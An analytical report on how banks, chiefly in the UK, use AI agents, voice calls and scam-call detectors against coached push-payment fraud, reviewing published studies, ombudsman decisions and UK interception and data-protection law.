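*Lloyds Is Using Agentic AI To Supercharge Its Fight Against Fraud*, a promotional article for the bank, describes a narrower use, in which the tool helps staff when the bank has blocked a debit card payment and can automate cancelling and replacing the card. These steps help if a thief has the card details. In a coached transfer, the customer passes the identity check and doesn't need a new card, so only the assessment of scam risk is likely to help.

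It is also unclear how widely Lloyds uses the tool. *Lloyds Deploys AI Agents To Prevent Payment Scams* (Davidson, 2026) reported on 23 June that the bank had launched agents that week to analyse payments in real time. *Lloyds to create 1,000 AI roles as agentic use grows* (Bacudo, 2026) also described such agents as in deployment. These agents may be a separate system that examines payments before anyone speaks to the customer. Lloyds has not published results for the tool or the agents.

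### Agents that wait for the customer to ask

Starling's Scam Intelligence agent questions the customer and gives its opinion on the payment without an employee taking part. It launched on 24 June 2026 as part of the bank's Starling Assistant, which runs on Google's Gemini model and lets customers type or speak. Starling Bank's *New AI feature detects romance scammers, investment heists and deepfake phishing attempts* (2026) doesn't mention the agent having any power to stop the payment.

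The bank has made the agent available to all five million of its customers, but they have to opt in and then bring up the payment themselves. A customer with a fraudster on the line is unlikely to do either. The agent is better suited to romance and investment scams, because the victims may have doubts they haven't told anyone about. *Talking to someone could be the strongest scam defence, CBA finds* (Martin, 2026) reports research by Commonwealth Bank in Australia, which found that scam victims often stay silent. Some may find it less embarrassing to ask an app than a person.

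Starling says that the earlier version of Scam Intelligence, which examined marketplace listings, increased the rate at which customers cancelled marketplace payments by 300%. If two customers in 100 used to cancel, a 300% increase would mean that eight now do. Starling doesn't say how many of the cancelled purchases were scams, and it has published no results for the newer agent.

NatWest has similar ambitions for Cora, its digital assistant. In February 2026, NatWest Group planned to give 25,000 customers an agent within Cora by the end of March. The agent would use OpenAI's models to answer questions about their spending. The bank planned to test spoken conversation with "human-like empathy, tone and inflection" later in the year. It also planned to let customers report and resolve fraud cases by talking to Cora.

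Customers normally report fraud after the money has gone, so this last feature would do little to prevent a coached payment, but it might help to recover the money. Even Mr P, who rang his bank soon after paying, lost most of what he had sent. If Cora took the report immediately and passed it straight to the receiving bank, customers could spend less time waiting for an employee.

Other banks use suppliers' software to contact customers automatically. FICO advertises software that can hold any number of individual exchanges at once, through each customer's preferred channel. It reports that at one unnamed bank, the share of cases resolved rose by 8%, incoming calls halved and customers replied 24% sooner. FICO also reports "600% fewer complaints", which is impossible because complaints can't fall by more than 100%.

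Even if the other figures are right, they mostly measure how efficiently the bank handles its alerts. When the bank messages a coached customer to ask whether a payment is genuine, she may tap "yes" within seconds because the fraudster has told her to. The bank would then record a quick reply and a resolved case.

### AI that telephones the customer

A web search on 6 December 2026 found only one company, Ant Group, that uses AI to call customers about suspicious transfers. Ant Group runs the Chinese payment service Alipay. According to Moomoo's *Alibaba's anti-fraud system for digital transactions*, Ant Group's AI assistant makes a 90-second call while the payment is under way, assesses the customer's answers in real time and can end the transaction. Zhao Ke, a company representative, said the call also gave customers a pause away from someone who was rushing them.

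Ant Group introduced the robot in 2019. BestHub's *ITU Approves Ant Group‑Led Interactive Intelligent Risk Control Standard* repeats the company's figures: 90% of elderly customers answered the calls, and the rate of stopped transfers rose by 40%. The company doesn't give the original rate, and a stopped transfer isn't necessarily a scam. The figures also don't show whether the AI can tell that a customer is being coached.

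The search found no UK bank that makes such calls. It was mostly in English and didn't cover Korean, Japanese or Indian banks, so there may be other examples in Asia. Suppliers do sell the technology. *Solving Suspicious Transaction Issues with AI Voicebots in Banking* (Bushra, 2025) is a sales page from one of them, but it isn't evidence that any bank uses the technology.

The fullest public description of how these calls should work is a Chinese industry guideline, BFIA's *Anti-fraud technical guidelines based on interactive risk prevention and control* (2023). BFIA is a financial technology alliance in Beijing, and the drafters included Ant Group and two of China's largest banks, ICBC and China Construction Bank. The guideline concerns payments that customers make themselves. When the ordinary fraud system is suspicious but can't decide, the process runs roughly as follows:

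1. The system chooses how to contact the customer. It might use a text or a pop-up for a moderate risk and a phone call for a high one.
2. The AI asks a question, then chooses the next one according to the answer.
3. One model estimates whether the customer's stated purpose is true. Another looks for emotion in her voice and words that might mean somebody is deceiving or forcing her.
4. If the system finds no fraud, the payment goes through quickly. Otherwise it can ask more questions or suspend the payment.

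In the guideline's example, a customer over 60 is transferring money in an investment app. The AI asks how she found the app and which company will receive the money. She replies that an "expert" in a group chat recommended it. The system can now look up the company's registered business while the AI asks whether she knows who the expert is. The AI then warns her to be careful with her retirement savings and offers to delay the transfer by 24 hours.

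The questions are good because they give the bank facts it can check, so it doesn't have to rely on her tone of voice. The ending is weaker because a customer who trusts the expert can decline the delay.

Developers can train an AI that talks to customers on calls by human staff, then improve it by trial and error, rewarding it when the customer avoids fraud or the system prevents a loss. Unless they also penalise it for stopping genuine payments, it will learn to stop too many of them.

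The guideline sets grades for several parts of the conversation:

| Measure | Top grade | Middle grade | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers the system reaches | 80% or more | 60% or more | 40% or more |
| Average length of conversation | Over 1 minute | Over 30 seconds | Over 30 seconds |
| Customers still on the line at that point | Over 70% | Over 70% | Over 50% |
| Types of script in use | More than 50 | More than 30 | More than 10 |
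| Time needed to adapt to a new scam | Up to 1 day | Up to 15 days | More than 30 days |

These are design targets, and the guideline doesn't report how any real system scored. British and American banks might struggle to reach even the lowest grade for contact if they relied on ordinary phone calls. ABA Banking Journal (2026), an American trade magazine, cites surveys in which roughly 85% of consumers said they no longer answer calls from unknown numbers.

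### A call about a held payment

The customer in the earlier example is trying to send £8,000 to a new payee after 40 minutes on the phone to a fraudster posing as her bank's fraud team. The bank has held the payment and now needs to speak to her.

An AI could ring her within seconds, but she is already on a call. She would see a second caller on her screen, and the fraudster could tell her that this was the criminal he had warned her about. The bank can wait while the money is on hold, so it would probably be better to put a message in her app, check with the network again whether she is still on the phone, and ring once she has hung up.

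When the customer answers, the caller has to prove that the call comes from the bank. Knowing her details isn't enough, because fraudsters may know them too. In the television station KTVU's *Officials warn of banking spoof callers draining customers' accounts*, an American victim says that fake bank staff read out her account number and knew her balance "down to the penny". She moved nearly $40,000 into a supposedly secure account. Fraudsters can also fake the number displayed on the customer's phone.

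A check in the banking app is stronger evidence. Westpac's SafeCall places the call itself through the app and shows the bank's branding and the reason for the call on the screen. The phone company Optus verifies the call.

The bank also has to confirm that it is speaking to the customer. If it asks for her security answers, it teaches her to give them to anyone who rings and claims to be the bank. Asking her to confirm the call inside the app avoids this. Text messages are a poor substitute, because customers can't easily tell which are genuine. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-4963604*, Lloyds customer Mrs M worried about trusting texts that were part of the bank's real security procedure.

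Suppose a customer tells her bank that an £8,000 payment is for a new kitchen while the fraudster, who has rung back on another phone, listens. If the bank's caller asks whether anyone has coached her, she will probably say no. The caller can still tell her that criminals pose as bank fraud teams and make up reasons for customers to give their bank. Lloyds Bank's *The seven words that reveal you're talking to a scammer* identifies the request to "move your money to a safe account" as the giveaway, and this customer has heard that request within the past hour.

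The caller should also send the warning to her app, so that she can read it again when the fraudster isn't talking. The caller can also ask for things the bank can check, such as the kitchen company's name and a copy of the invoice. The fraudster may be able to forge an invoice, but he has to do it quickly and make it match the account.

If the fraudster is listening when the bank says it held the payment partly because the customer was on a call, he may learn to have his next victim hang up before paying.

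If an AI is making the call, it should bring in a person when the customer asks for one, sounds frightened, contradicts herself or keeps repeating the same sentence. The employee should receive the transcript so that the customer doesn't have to start again. This only works if an employee is available, because waiting in a queue after the AI's call is worse than waiting before it. The fraudster can use that time to prepare the customer for the next conversation.

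The employee may not be able to settle the matter either. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6213346*, Ms H wanted to send £2,000 to an investment. A member of Lloyds' fraud team spoke to her, was not satisfied and asked her to visit a branch with her debit card and identification. She was staying in a remote part of the UK and didn't have the card with her. The Chinese guideline lists video calls as an option, which might have spared her the journey.

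Finally, the bank has to decide who can release the money. An employee can later correct the mistake if the AI wrongly keeps the hold, but the £8,000 will probably be gone if the AI wrongly releases the payment.

The size of this risk depends on how well the AI recognises a false explanation. A system has to detect just over half of customers' lies to earn the Chinese guideline's top grade. Suppose a bank holds 400 payments of £8,000 each, and 100 of them are scams with coached customers. This matches the ratio of three false alarms to one scam that FICO's consultant reported. If the AI only just earned the top grade and could release every payment whose explanation it did not flag as false, nearly 50 scams worth almost £400,000 would go through.

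The sending bank's half of the refunds would be almost £200,000, or about £500 for each of the 400 held payments. That would pay for a lot of staff time. Staff would miss some of these scams too, so the bank wouldn't save the whole amount. Still, it would be reckless to let an AI release large payments because the customer's story sounded true. It could more safely release a payment when independent evidence supported her story, for example if the receiving account had belonged to a known kitchen company for ten years.

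### What AI does better, and what staff do better

Three quarters of the customers in that example were making genuine payments, and for them the main advantage of AI is that it can answer immediately. In August 2023 Lloyds blocked a payment by Mr A and asked him to ring its fraud department. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4742066*, he waited a long time, reached an adviser whose computer then had problems, and was left on hold until the adviser cut him off. He had to call several more times.

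The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5685100* concerns Mr W, who tried to move money to another account in his own name in February 2025. Lloyds declined the payment and suspended his online banking, and he objected to having to phone and answer questions. An AI in the app might have asked the same questions in a minute or two, but Lloyds would have had to let him reach it while his online banking was suspended.

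Cost is another reason for banks to prefer AI. Carolyn McCann, who runs Westpac's consumer division, told investors that a simple sale costs the bank A$500 in a branch, A$200 through the call centre and close to nothing in the app. These figures are for sales, not fraud calls, but the difference helps explain why banks want to automate conversations.

An AI can also give every customer the same warning and keep a record of it. A stored transcript would have settled the dispute between HSBC and Mrs E over what staff had told her.

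Fraudsters also benefit from the AI's consistency. They can open accounts, attempt suspicious payments and find out which explanations the AI accepts. An answer that works once may work for every customer they coach until the bank changes the system, which is why the Chinese guideline's grades for adapting quickly and varying the script matter. Human staff are less predictable and may ask something the fraudster hasn't prepared for.

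Trust is probably the best reason to have staff, rather than AI, talk to the customer. A customer who thinks she is helping the police has to believe her bank over a man who has spent hours gaining her confidence. Commonwealth Bank's research suggests that talking to another person may be the strongest defence against scams. McCann thinks that customers are "some way away" from trusting AI to move their money, and customers who feel that way may also not believe an AI that tells them to stop a transfer.

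Employees can also depart from the script when something sounds wrong. They don't always do so, as when Mrs C gave a believable answer in her branch. AI advice could make them less likely to question the customer further, because an employee with a queue of callers and a screen showing "low risk" may accept the rating without much thought. Lloyds makes its staff accountable for the decision, but this protects the customer only if employees have enough time and information to disagree with the AI.

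On present evidence, I would have the AI answer the customer first, collect the facts and quickly release payments that the bank can verify independently. I would have staff handle cases where the bank suspects coaching. No bank has published a trial comparing AI with staff on real customers, so I base this on the harm each kind of mistake would do rather than on measured performance.

### How real automated calls could help fake ones

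Customers expect their bank to ring when it suspects fraud, and criminals exploit this. Finance Alliance's *How financial services firms can protect against AI fraud* describes a Chase customer in the United States who lost more than $120,000. The call came from a number that matched Chase's customer service line, and the caller asked him to verify a suspicious transaction. *Scam Likely*, by the law firm Miller Nash, describes another victim who was so relieved to hear from "the bank" that they told the caller, "thank goodness my bank has my back".

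These calls are already common. In April 2026 the American telecoms regulator, the FCC, proposed fining a phone provider $4.5 million for letting through tens of thousands of fake bank calls.

At the moment, a synthetic voice claiming to be the bank might make a customer suspicious. If her bank regularly used one to call her, a synthetic voice would no longer be a warning sign. Fraudsters could then use AI to call thousands of people with a convincing imitation of the bank's fraud check, and bring in a person only when someone responded.

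A bank's automated voice would not be difficult to imitate. The Philadelphia Fed's *AI-Enabled Fraud Is on the Rise* describes a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates who approved a $35 million transfer because he heard an AI-generated copy of the voice of an executive he had spoken to before. Samples of a bank's automated voice would be easier to obtain than samples of an executive's, because any customer who received a call could record it.

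A bank could avoid the problem by promising that its AI will never telephone anyone. Customers would then know that any automated call claiming to come from the bank was fake. The promise would rule out calls like Ant Group's, and the bank would still need staff to ring people who don't use its app. But most UK scam payments go through mobile banking, so the AI can usually question the customer in the app when she pays, without ringing her.

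## How well coaching can be detected from a conversation

By the time a bank questions a coached customer, the fraudster has told her what to say. Software on her phone could look for signs of fraud in what the caller says, and software at the bank could look for signs of coaching in how she answers.

The bank's task is much harder than the telephone network's. A fraudster has to ask for money at some point and usually needs a threat or a promise to get it, so his side of the call contains evidence. A coached customer may tell the bank only that she is paying for a new kitchen, which is what someone really buying a kitchen would say.

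Nearly all the published research tests whether software can recognise the fraudster's call. The results are somewhat relevant to handset warnings, but they provide little evidence about whether a bank could recognise a coached customer.

### From sound to an alert

Detectors for scam calls differ in the details, but most follow steps like these:

1. Speech recognition software turns the call into text.
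2. The detector cuts the text into blocks, because small language models cope badly with long transcripts.
3. A language model scores each block for how much it resembles a scam.
4. The detector combines these scores into one score for the call so far.
5. If the combined score passes a threshold, the customer gets a warning.

Sim and Kim (2025), in *Detecting Voice Phishing with Precision*, built a detector of this kind for Korean calls, starting from existing transcripts. They further trained Llama 3, a small, freely available language model, on scores that the larger GPT-4o gave to sample blocks. Their instructions to the model list 11 warning signs, such as an official saying that criminals have used the customer's account, or a request to pay with gift cards. The model then scores each block from 0 to 10.

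To combine the scores, Sim and Kim take an average in which longer blocks count for more:

P = (l₁/L) × P₁ + (l₂/L) × P₂ + …

P₁ is the score of the first block, l₁ is its length, and L is the length of the whole transcript. This weighted average works if the whole call sounds like a scam. But if a call has ten blocks of equal length, nine of friendly chat that score 1 and one demand for money that scores 10, the average is only 1.9.

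A detector can avoid this by giving more weight to suspicious parts of the call. Vo, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late*, score each part from 0 to 1 and weight it in proportion to e^(qs), where s is the score and q is a number the system learns in training. If q were 5, nine parts scoring 0.1 and one scoring 1 would have a weighted average of 0.92, compared with a plain average of 0.19. But one misunderstood remark can then set off an alert.

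*Robot Operator* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses a cruder rule for a household robot that answers internet calls before its owner does. The robot gives a warning if half the sentences in a three-minute period fall into categories that the researchers associate with fraud. These categories include sharing experiences of fraud and giving reminders about internet fraud, so a daughter ringing to warn her father about a scam might set off the alarm, as might a bank's fraud team. The paper reports no accuracy results.

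Some detectors skip the transcript and analyse the sound directly. Vo and colleagues' system gives its first score after 10 seconds and updates it every 2 seconds. But *Poster: Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026) tested commercial models on 100 calls, and they did better with transcripts than with audio. This was mainly because the models' content filters blocked some recordings that contained swearing, intimidation or people posing as the police, which are often present in real scam calls.

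### Early warnings and accurate warnings

A detector that waits for more of the call makes fewer mistakes, but by then the customer may have sent the money. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off with five large language models in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*. The study used Chinese transcripts and involved no users.

The models labelled the call "fraud" or "safe" after each person spoke. They caught at least 98% of the scams. Their precision was at least 94% on real calls taken from video sites. On synthetic calls, where the innocent conversations deliberately contained suspicious words, precision ranged from 70% to 94%. In one false alarm, an airline agent mentioned a payment while helping a customer rebook a flight.

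When the models could also answer "uncertain", precision on the synthetic calls rose from 70% to 83% for one model and from 70% to 85% for another. Across all the models and both sets of calls, recall fell to between 90% and 98%. The warnings also came later. In a call from a fake police officer, the first version gave a warning at the sixth utterance, when he mentioned credit card fraud. The version that could answer "uncertain" gave no warning until the tenth, when he asked for identity card details.

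A detector might also be used to predict what the caller will do next. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,645 synthetic Chinese scam calls to test whether software can forecast a request for personal information or for money. The forecast could help to determine the response, such as blocking payments if a request for money is forecast.

The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it raised the alarm on no more than 10% of the scam calls that never reached the predicted request. In 40 test calls, the caller asked for information and later for money. One detector gave a warning at least one turn before the demand for money in 75% of these calls. A version of GPT-4.1 mini that the researchers had trained further did so in only 18%, but in 93% of 27 calls where the caller demanded money without first asking for information. These groups are small, but the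 gap suggests that a detector's warning time depends heavily on the type of scam.

The calls are also short, with the scammer taking about six turns on average. Mrs Y's fraudster kept her busy for most of a day, so a detector would have had much longer to find evidence, but also much more harmless conversation that it could wrongly flag.

Even a timely warning has to change the customer's mind. *SCRIPTMIND*, whose simulated call from a fake prosecutor compared a single warning with none, also had a third group. At each stage of the call, people in that group saw a prediction of what the caller would say next. The average suspicion scores at the last two stages were:

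| Stage of the call | No warning | Single warning | Predictions throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for financial information | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Summons for investigation | 4.4 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

The single warning appeared only when the caller asked for financial information. The overall difference of 0.4 points between the group that saw it and the unwarned group includes three stages before the warning, so it understates the warning's effect. By the end, one well-timed warning had worked almost as well as predictions throughout. However, the researchers had told participants that the caller might be a scammer, and they measured suspicion, not whether anyone would have paid.

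### How the detectors score

The most encouraging results on real calls come from large models. *One Size Fits All?* (Wang, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them on transcripts of real Chinese calls and found accuracy of 96% to 98%. Small models that might run on a phone did much worse. One caught 98% of the scams, but only 57% of its alarms were correct. Another missed half the scams, though 83% of its alarms were correct.

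The main results for recognising scam calls are:

| Study | Calls in the test | Language | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Synthetic | English | 97% accuracy |
| Vo and colleagues | TeleAntiFraud-28K collection | Mandarin | 71% accuracy |
| Shen and colleagues | Real | Chinese | 94% to 100% precision |
| Shen and colleagues | Synthetic | Chinese | 70% to 94% precision |
| Sim and Kim | Mostly real scam calls, ordinary innocent calls | Korean | 100% accuracy |
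| Sim and Kim | Mostly real scam calls, innocent calls that resemble scams | Korean | 95% accuracy |
| *SCRIPTMIND* | Real scam calls, genuine police summonses | Korean | 98% accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues | Real, large models | Chinese | 96% to 98% accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues | Real, small models | Chinese | 62% to 79% accuracy |

A detector's measured accuracy depends heavily on which innocent calls are used to test it. Most earlier Korean research compared scams with everyday conversations or customer complaints, which few people would mistake for a scam. Sim and Kim wrote 58 harder examples, including a real police summons, a bank describing a loan, and a friend talking about a scam call she had received. KoBERT, an older language model, got 98.5% right in the ordinary test but only 56% with the harder calls, little better than guessing. The accuracy of Sim and Kim's own detector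 fell much less, from 100% to 95%.

*SCRIPTMIND* also used difficult innocent calls, and the small model with extra training beat GPT-4o on that test. GPT-4o missed almost no scams, but it wrongly flagged about 20% of the innocent examples, compared with about 2% for the small model. However, all 571 scam calls came from people posing as prosecutors, so the result may not carry over to scams that involve a fake bank employee or a romance.

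A detector can also score well on a synthetic test by using patterns that come from how the researchers made the calls. Vo and colleagues tested a simple program that used only the length of each call. In the English test, its combined version ranked a scam call above an innocent one about 86% of the time. Length is a poor guide to fraud in real life, so the scam and innocent scripts must differ in ways that have little to do with deception. A more complex detector may rely on the same differences.

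Their full detector ranked the calls correctly more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy was only 71% on the Mandarin collection, where answering "scam" every time would have scored 53%. Even the Mandarin result may not show how the detector would perform on real calls, because the public part of that collection is synthetic too, according to Lee and colleagues.

Most of these tests also contain a far higher proportion of scams than real calls do. In Vo and colleagues' English test, half the calls were scams. At one possible threshold, the detector missed about 3.3% of the scams and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the innocent calls. If a detector with the same error rates screened 100,000 phone calls, of which 100 were scams, it would catch about 97 scams and raise about 3,300 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of its warnings would be correct.

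Lee and colleagues' test can't measure false alarms on legitimate calls, such as those from a dentist or a builder, because every call in it is a scam. Their 10% limit on false alarms applies only to scam calls that didn't lead to a particular request.

Fraudsters also change what they say, and reworded scams can lower a detector's accuracy.

### Recognising a scam from the customer's answers

*The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the conversation between a bank and its customer. Its system, EARS, analyses what a customer says when the bank asks about a flagged payment, then shows the employee what kind of scam this appears to be.

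The researchers first trained EARS on 37,569 scam reports from a public American website, then trained and tested it on 1,115 conversations between banks and customers. Charm Security, a company that took part in the research, generated these conversations, although the paper's abstract calls them "real-world". Privacy rules restricted the sharing of real calls, so the company modelled the conversations on real fraud investigations.

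EARS sorts scams into 18 types. The best version picked the right type about 75% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-5.4 given a few examples. In about half of its mistakes, EARS confused closely related types, such as a fake job offer and unpaid "trial" work. The right type was among its first three guesses for 91% of turns.

The system was right 56% to 58% of the time when the customer first said something that pointed to a scam. One more answer raised its accuracy by 11 to 16 percentage points, and after six more it reached 78% to 79%. An employee using such a tool should therefore ask at least one more question before choosing a warning.

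This could help with someone like Miss M, who told Santander the truth as soon as it rang her. The customer in the paper's sample conversation is just as open. He explains that an electricity company threatened to cut off his power unless he paid with gift cards, and the employee tells him that real utilities don't do this.

A coached customer would leave out the threat and the gift cards. EARS treats a conversation as legitimate until the customer says something that suggests a scam, so a good cover story could prevent it from flagging anything. The labels record the type of scam but not whether anyone had coached the customer, so the results can't show how often coached customers would go undetected.

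### Background voices, pauses and stress

The audio of a call might reveal coaching even if the customer's words seem ordinary. Westpac says its staff call assistant can detect a scammer coaching a customer in the background.

Even if the fraudster is speaking close to the customer's phone, the phone may filter out his voice as background noise before the sound reaches the bank. Software that detects a second voice still has to determine whether the speaker is telling the customer what to say.

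Pauses can also be an unreliable sign of coaching. A customer listening to instructions might take longer to answer, especially when the bank asks something the fraudster didn't expect. But an uncoached customer also pauses while she looks for an invoice, translates the question or waits for a slow connection. A bank could compare how quickly a customer gives her date of birth with how quickly she explains the payment, but it would need to know how much this difference varies among uncoached customers, including those with a hearing loss or a speech impairment.

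Other software is designed to infer stress or deceit from the voice itself. From 2007, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions tested this approach, called "voice risk analysis", in councils' phone calls with benefit claimants. The software checked for changes in the voice that might indicate stress, and staff could then question the claimant more closely. The department abandoned the idea in 2010 because its trials had not shown that the technology worked consistently.

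In an American field test from the same period, researchers led by Kelly Damphousse had a better way to check who was lying. They asked people who had just arrived at an Oklahoma jail whether they had recently taken drugs, then compared the answers with urine tests. The two commercial voice analysis programs they tested detected on average only about 15% of the lies.

These results are old, and newer software may be better, but suppliers still need to show this in a similar test. Clearspeed, which sells software for "assessing risk in speech", offers to help banks stop fraud without holding up genuine push payments, and describes its analysis as highly precise and accurate. A bank would need results from its own kind of calls before relying on this advertising.

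Even a perfect stress detector would not reveal whether a customer had been coached. Someone sending the deposit for her first house may be very nervous, and questions about fraud may make her more so. Mrs C believed she was helping the police, so she might have sounded calm while giving the bank a false reason for the payment. A customer facing threats, like Mrs E, might well sound frightened. Her fear would be a good reason for an employee to slow down and ask if she is safe, but it wouldn't establish that she was lying.

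### The missing recordings of coached customers

Researchers have found it easier to study fraudsters than victims. *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (Wood, Kepkowski and colleagues, 2023) used YouTube recordings of people who pretend to be victims to waste scammers' time. It analysed mainly what the scammers said, because the "victims" were acting. South Korea's authorities have released hundreds of real scam calls, which made Sim and Kim's work and *SCRIPTMIND* possible, but these recordings don't include what the customer later told her bank.

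No comparable public collection of calls between banks and coached customers appears to exist. To train and test a coaching detector, researchers would need recordings of at least four kinds of customer:

- customers whom a fraudster coached live, during the call with the bank
- customers who rehearsed their answers with him beforehand
- scam victims whom nobody coached
- genuine customers, including nervous ones and people with a relative helping them

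Banks already record many of these calls and could match them with later scam claims. A claim would confirm the scam, but someone would still have to interview the victim or read the fraudster's messages to confirm the coaching, and victims are sometimes too ashamed to explain everything. Each call's label should also include when the coaching took place, because a background voice can reveal only coaching during the call.

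Genuine calls are difficult to label too. If the bank released a payment and nobody complained, the customer may have been honest, or she may not yet have realised that she was a victim. Researchers would have to wait before labelling these calls genuine, perhaps for more than a year for investments. They should also test the detector on later calls than those they trained it on. Otherwise, it may just recognise a cover story that one gang gave to many customers.

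The test would need about 1,750 calls. If a detector caught about 80% of coached customers, 250 coached calls would be enough to measure that rate to within about five percentage points. Measuring a false alarm rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point would take roughly 1,500 genuine calls. A large bank probably has that many recordings, so the main obstacles are labelling them reliably and getting permission to use them.

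Until then, researchers could ask volunteers to explain payments to real bank staff, with some telling the truth and others repeating a fraudster's story. Some of those with a false story could have a coach on another phone. The volunteers wouldn't be as frightened or as trusting as real victims, but the experiment could show whether staff and software can tell a rehearsed answer from an honest one.

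## What privacy law allows when calls and voices are analysed

Scam-detection software may be legal on a customer's own phone but illegal in her phone company's network, even if it analyses the same conversation. British law makes it a crime to listen in on other people's calls, with few exceptions. Banks have more freedom, because the calls they want to analyse are their own. But data protection law limits what a bank may infer from a customer's voice and what it may let software decide.

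### The call between the customer and the fraudster

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* makes it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to intercept a call intentionally without lawful authority. Intercepting a call means, roughly, making its content available during transmission to someone who is not on the call.

Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a phone company can't rely on its customer's consent alone to analyse a call. The other person must also consent, unless a public authority has authorised the surveillance under separate laws. A fraudster has no reason to agree. The company could play an announcement and treat anyone who stayed on the line as having consented. But it would have to play it to the customer's friends and family too, and a court might not accept silence as consent.

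The Act also lets telecoms companies intercept calls for purposes relating to "the provision or operation of the service". These include combating anything that could affect the network or the devices attached to it. Malicious software fits that description, but a lie about a safe account does not, because it affects the customer and not her phone. A company could argue, with some support from the wording, that scam screening is part of the service it provides. If that argument failed, the company might have committed an offence on every call it analysed.

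Handset software largely avoids the problem. When Google's or LG Uplus's software analyses a call, the audio stays on the phone, so nobody except the customer gains access to what the caller said. That would change if an app sent the transcript to its supplier's server. Passing alerts to a bank, as KT planned in South Korea, would also be harder to justify in the UK, because an alert reveals something about the conversation.

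Scam Signal doesn't use the content of calls, so it doesn't raise the question of interception. Data protection law and separate rules on how networks use call records still apply, because the data concerns an identifiable customer.

### The call between the customer and the bank

A bank can analyse calls on its own phone system under the *Investigatory Powers (Interception by Businesses etc.) Regulations* (2018). These allow a business to monitor or record calls relevant to its work for several purposes, including preventing or detecting crime. The business must make all reasonable efforts to tell people who use the system that it may do so, which is one reason callers hear a recorded announcement. The permission covers only the bank's own system, so it doesn't let the bank listen to the customer's call with the fraudster, even if both calls are happening at once.

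The bank also needs a legal basis for using the customer's personal data. Consent is a poor choice, because the fraudster could tell the customer to refuse. The data protection regulator, the ICO, also considers it misleading to ask for consent if the organisation would go ahead without it.

Since 5 February 2026, the law has offered another basis for using personal data, called "recognised legitimate interest". It covers a list of approved purposes, and an organisation that relies on it doesn't have to weigh its purpose against the customer's interests. According to the ICO's *Crime condition*, one approved purpose is preventing crime, including scams aimed at individuals. The analysis must still be a targeted and proportionate way to prevent crime, so a bank could justify analysing calls about suspicious payments more easily than calls about changes of address.

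A bank can't use this basis if software alone makes a significant decision about the customer. In that case, the ICO's *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026; ADM means automated decision-making) suggests that a financial firm fighting fraud would probably rely on ordinary "legitimate interests", which do require it to weigh the effect on the customer. So a bank might need different legal bases for a staff call assistant and a system that refuses payments automatically, even if both use the same model.

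Banks already use AI on customers' calls for other purposes, such as NatWest Group's automated call summaries. Training a coaching detector on old recordings would be a new use of the data, but the law makes allowance for reusing data to prevent crime. The ICO's *Crime compatibility condition* says that organisations can in most cases rely on recognised legitimate interest for such reuse. This should make it easier for a bank to build the collection of coached calls that researchers lack, although the bank would have to justify sharing the recordings with anyone else.

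### When a voice or a vulnerability gets extra protection

Data protection law gives extra protection to "special category" data, which includes health information and biometric data used to identify someone. Whether a voice recording qualifies depends on why an organisation processes it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

If a bank uses a voiceprint to confirm that the caller is its customer, the voiceprint is special category data, which has extra legal protection. Software that only detects long pauses or a second voice doesn't identify anybody. But if the bank compared the second voice with recordings of known fraudsters to find out who was speaking, the extra protection would apply to the fraudster's voice too.

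Vulnerability is not itself special category data, but a bank may infer it from data that is. Under the ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), an inference counts as special category data if the organisation intends to infer something about, say, a person's health, or to treat them differently because of the inference, however confident the organisation is and whether or not it is right. A note that a customer "may have dementia" would therefore be health data even if she was only tired, while a note that she "sounds frightened and rushed" probably would not.

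To use health data, a bank needs a further legal condition as well as its ordinary legal basis. For fraud detection, the ICO thinks this condition is likely to be the prevention or detection of unlawful acts, and the bank must show that using the data is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, describes another recognised legitimate interest, protecting vulnerable people from harm. This could supply the ordinary basis but not the further condition.

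### When software alone holds the payment

Until February 2026, UK law prohibited organisations, with a few exceptions, from letting software alone make significant decisions about people. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this with what Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* calls a "more flexible regime". The new rules are in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, which began as *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016).

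Banks may now automate most of these decisions if they provide certain safeguards. Stricter limits still apply to special category data. If an automatic refusal depends even partly on an inference about the customer's health, the bank needs either her explicit consent or both a reason based on her contract or the law and a substantial public interest. It would be simpler to keep such inferences out of the automatic score and let staff consider them.

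A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the customer or affects her to a similar degree. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives an automatic freeze on a bank account for suspected fraud as an example of a decision that can qualify. A hold on one payment is less drastic, but it could make a customer lose the house she is buying. If an organisation can't reliably tell which customers a decision will seriously affect, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to every customer.

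On the ICO's reading, the rules would probably apply to payments as follows:

| How the bank responds | Do the safeguards apply? |
|---|---|
| The app shows a warning, and the customer can continue | Probably not, because she can still pay |
| The system stops every payment above a limit that staff have set | Probably not, because it only applies a simple human rule |
| Software scores the payment and holds it until an employee is free | Yes, if the delay affects her seriously, because the hold begins before the review |
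| Software recommends a refusal, and a trained employee examines the evidence and decides | No |
| Software recommends a refusal, and an employee approves it without looking | Yes, if the refusal affects her seriously |

The second row shows a slightly perverse result, because a crude limit that stops hundreds of genuine payments may fall outside the rules while a more precise model has to comply with them.

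The last two rows depend on how staff work in practice. The ICO expects the employee to understand the system's limitations, consider the relevant facts and have the authority to change the outcome. This has to happen for every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. Lloyds lets its staff override its AI, but under this test they would also need the time and training to do so.

Where the safeguards apply, the bank must tell the customer about the decision and let her give her side, contest the decision and have a person review it. A fraudster could coach her to ask for a review, but her right to one does not entitle her to have the payment released.

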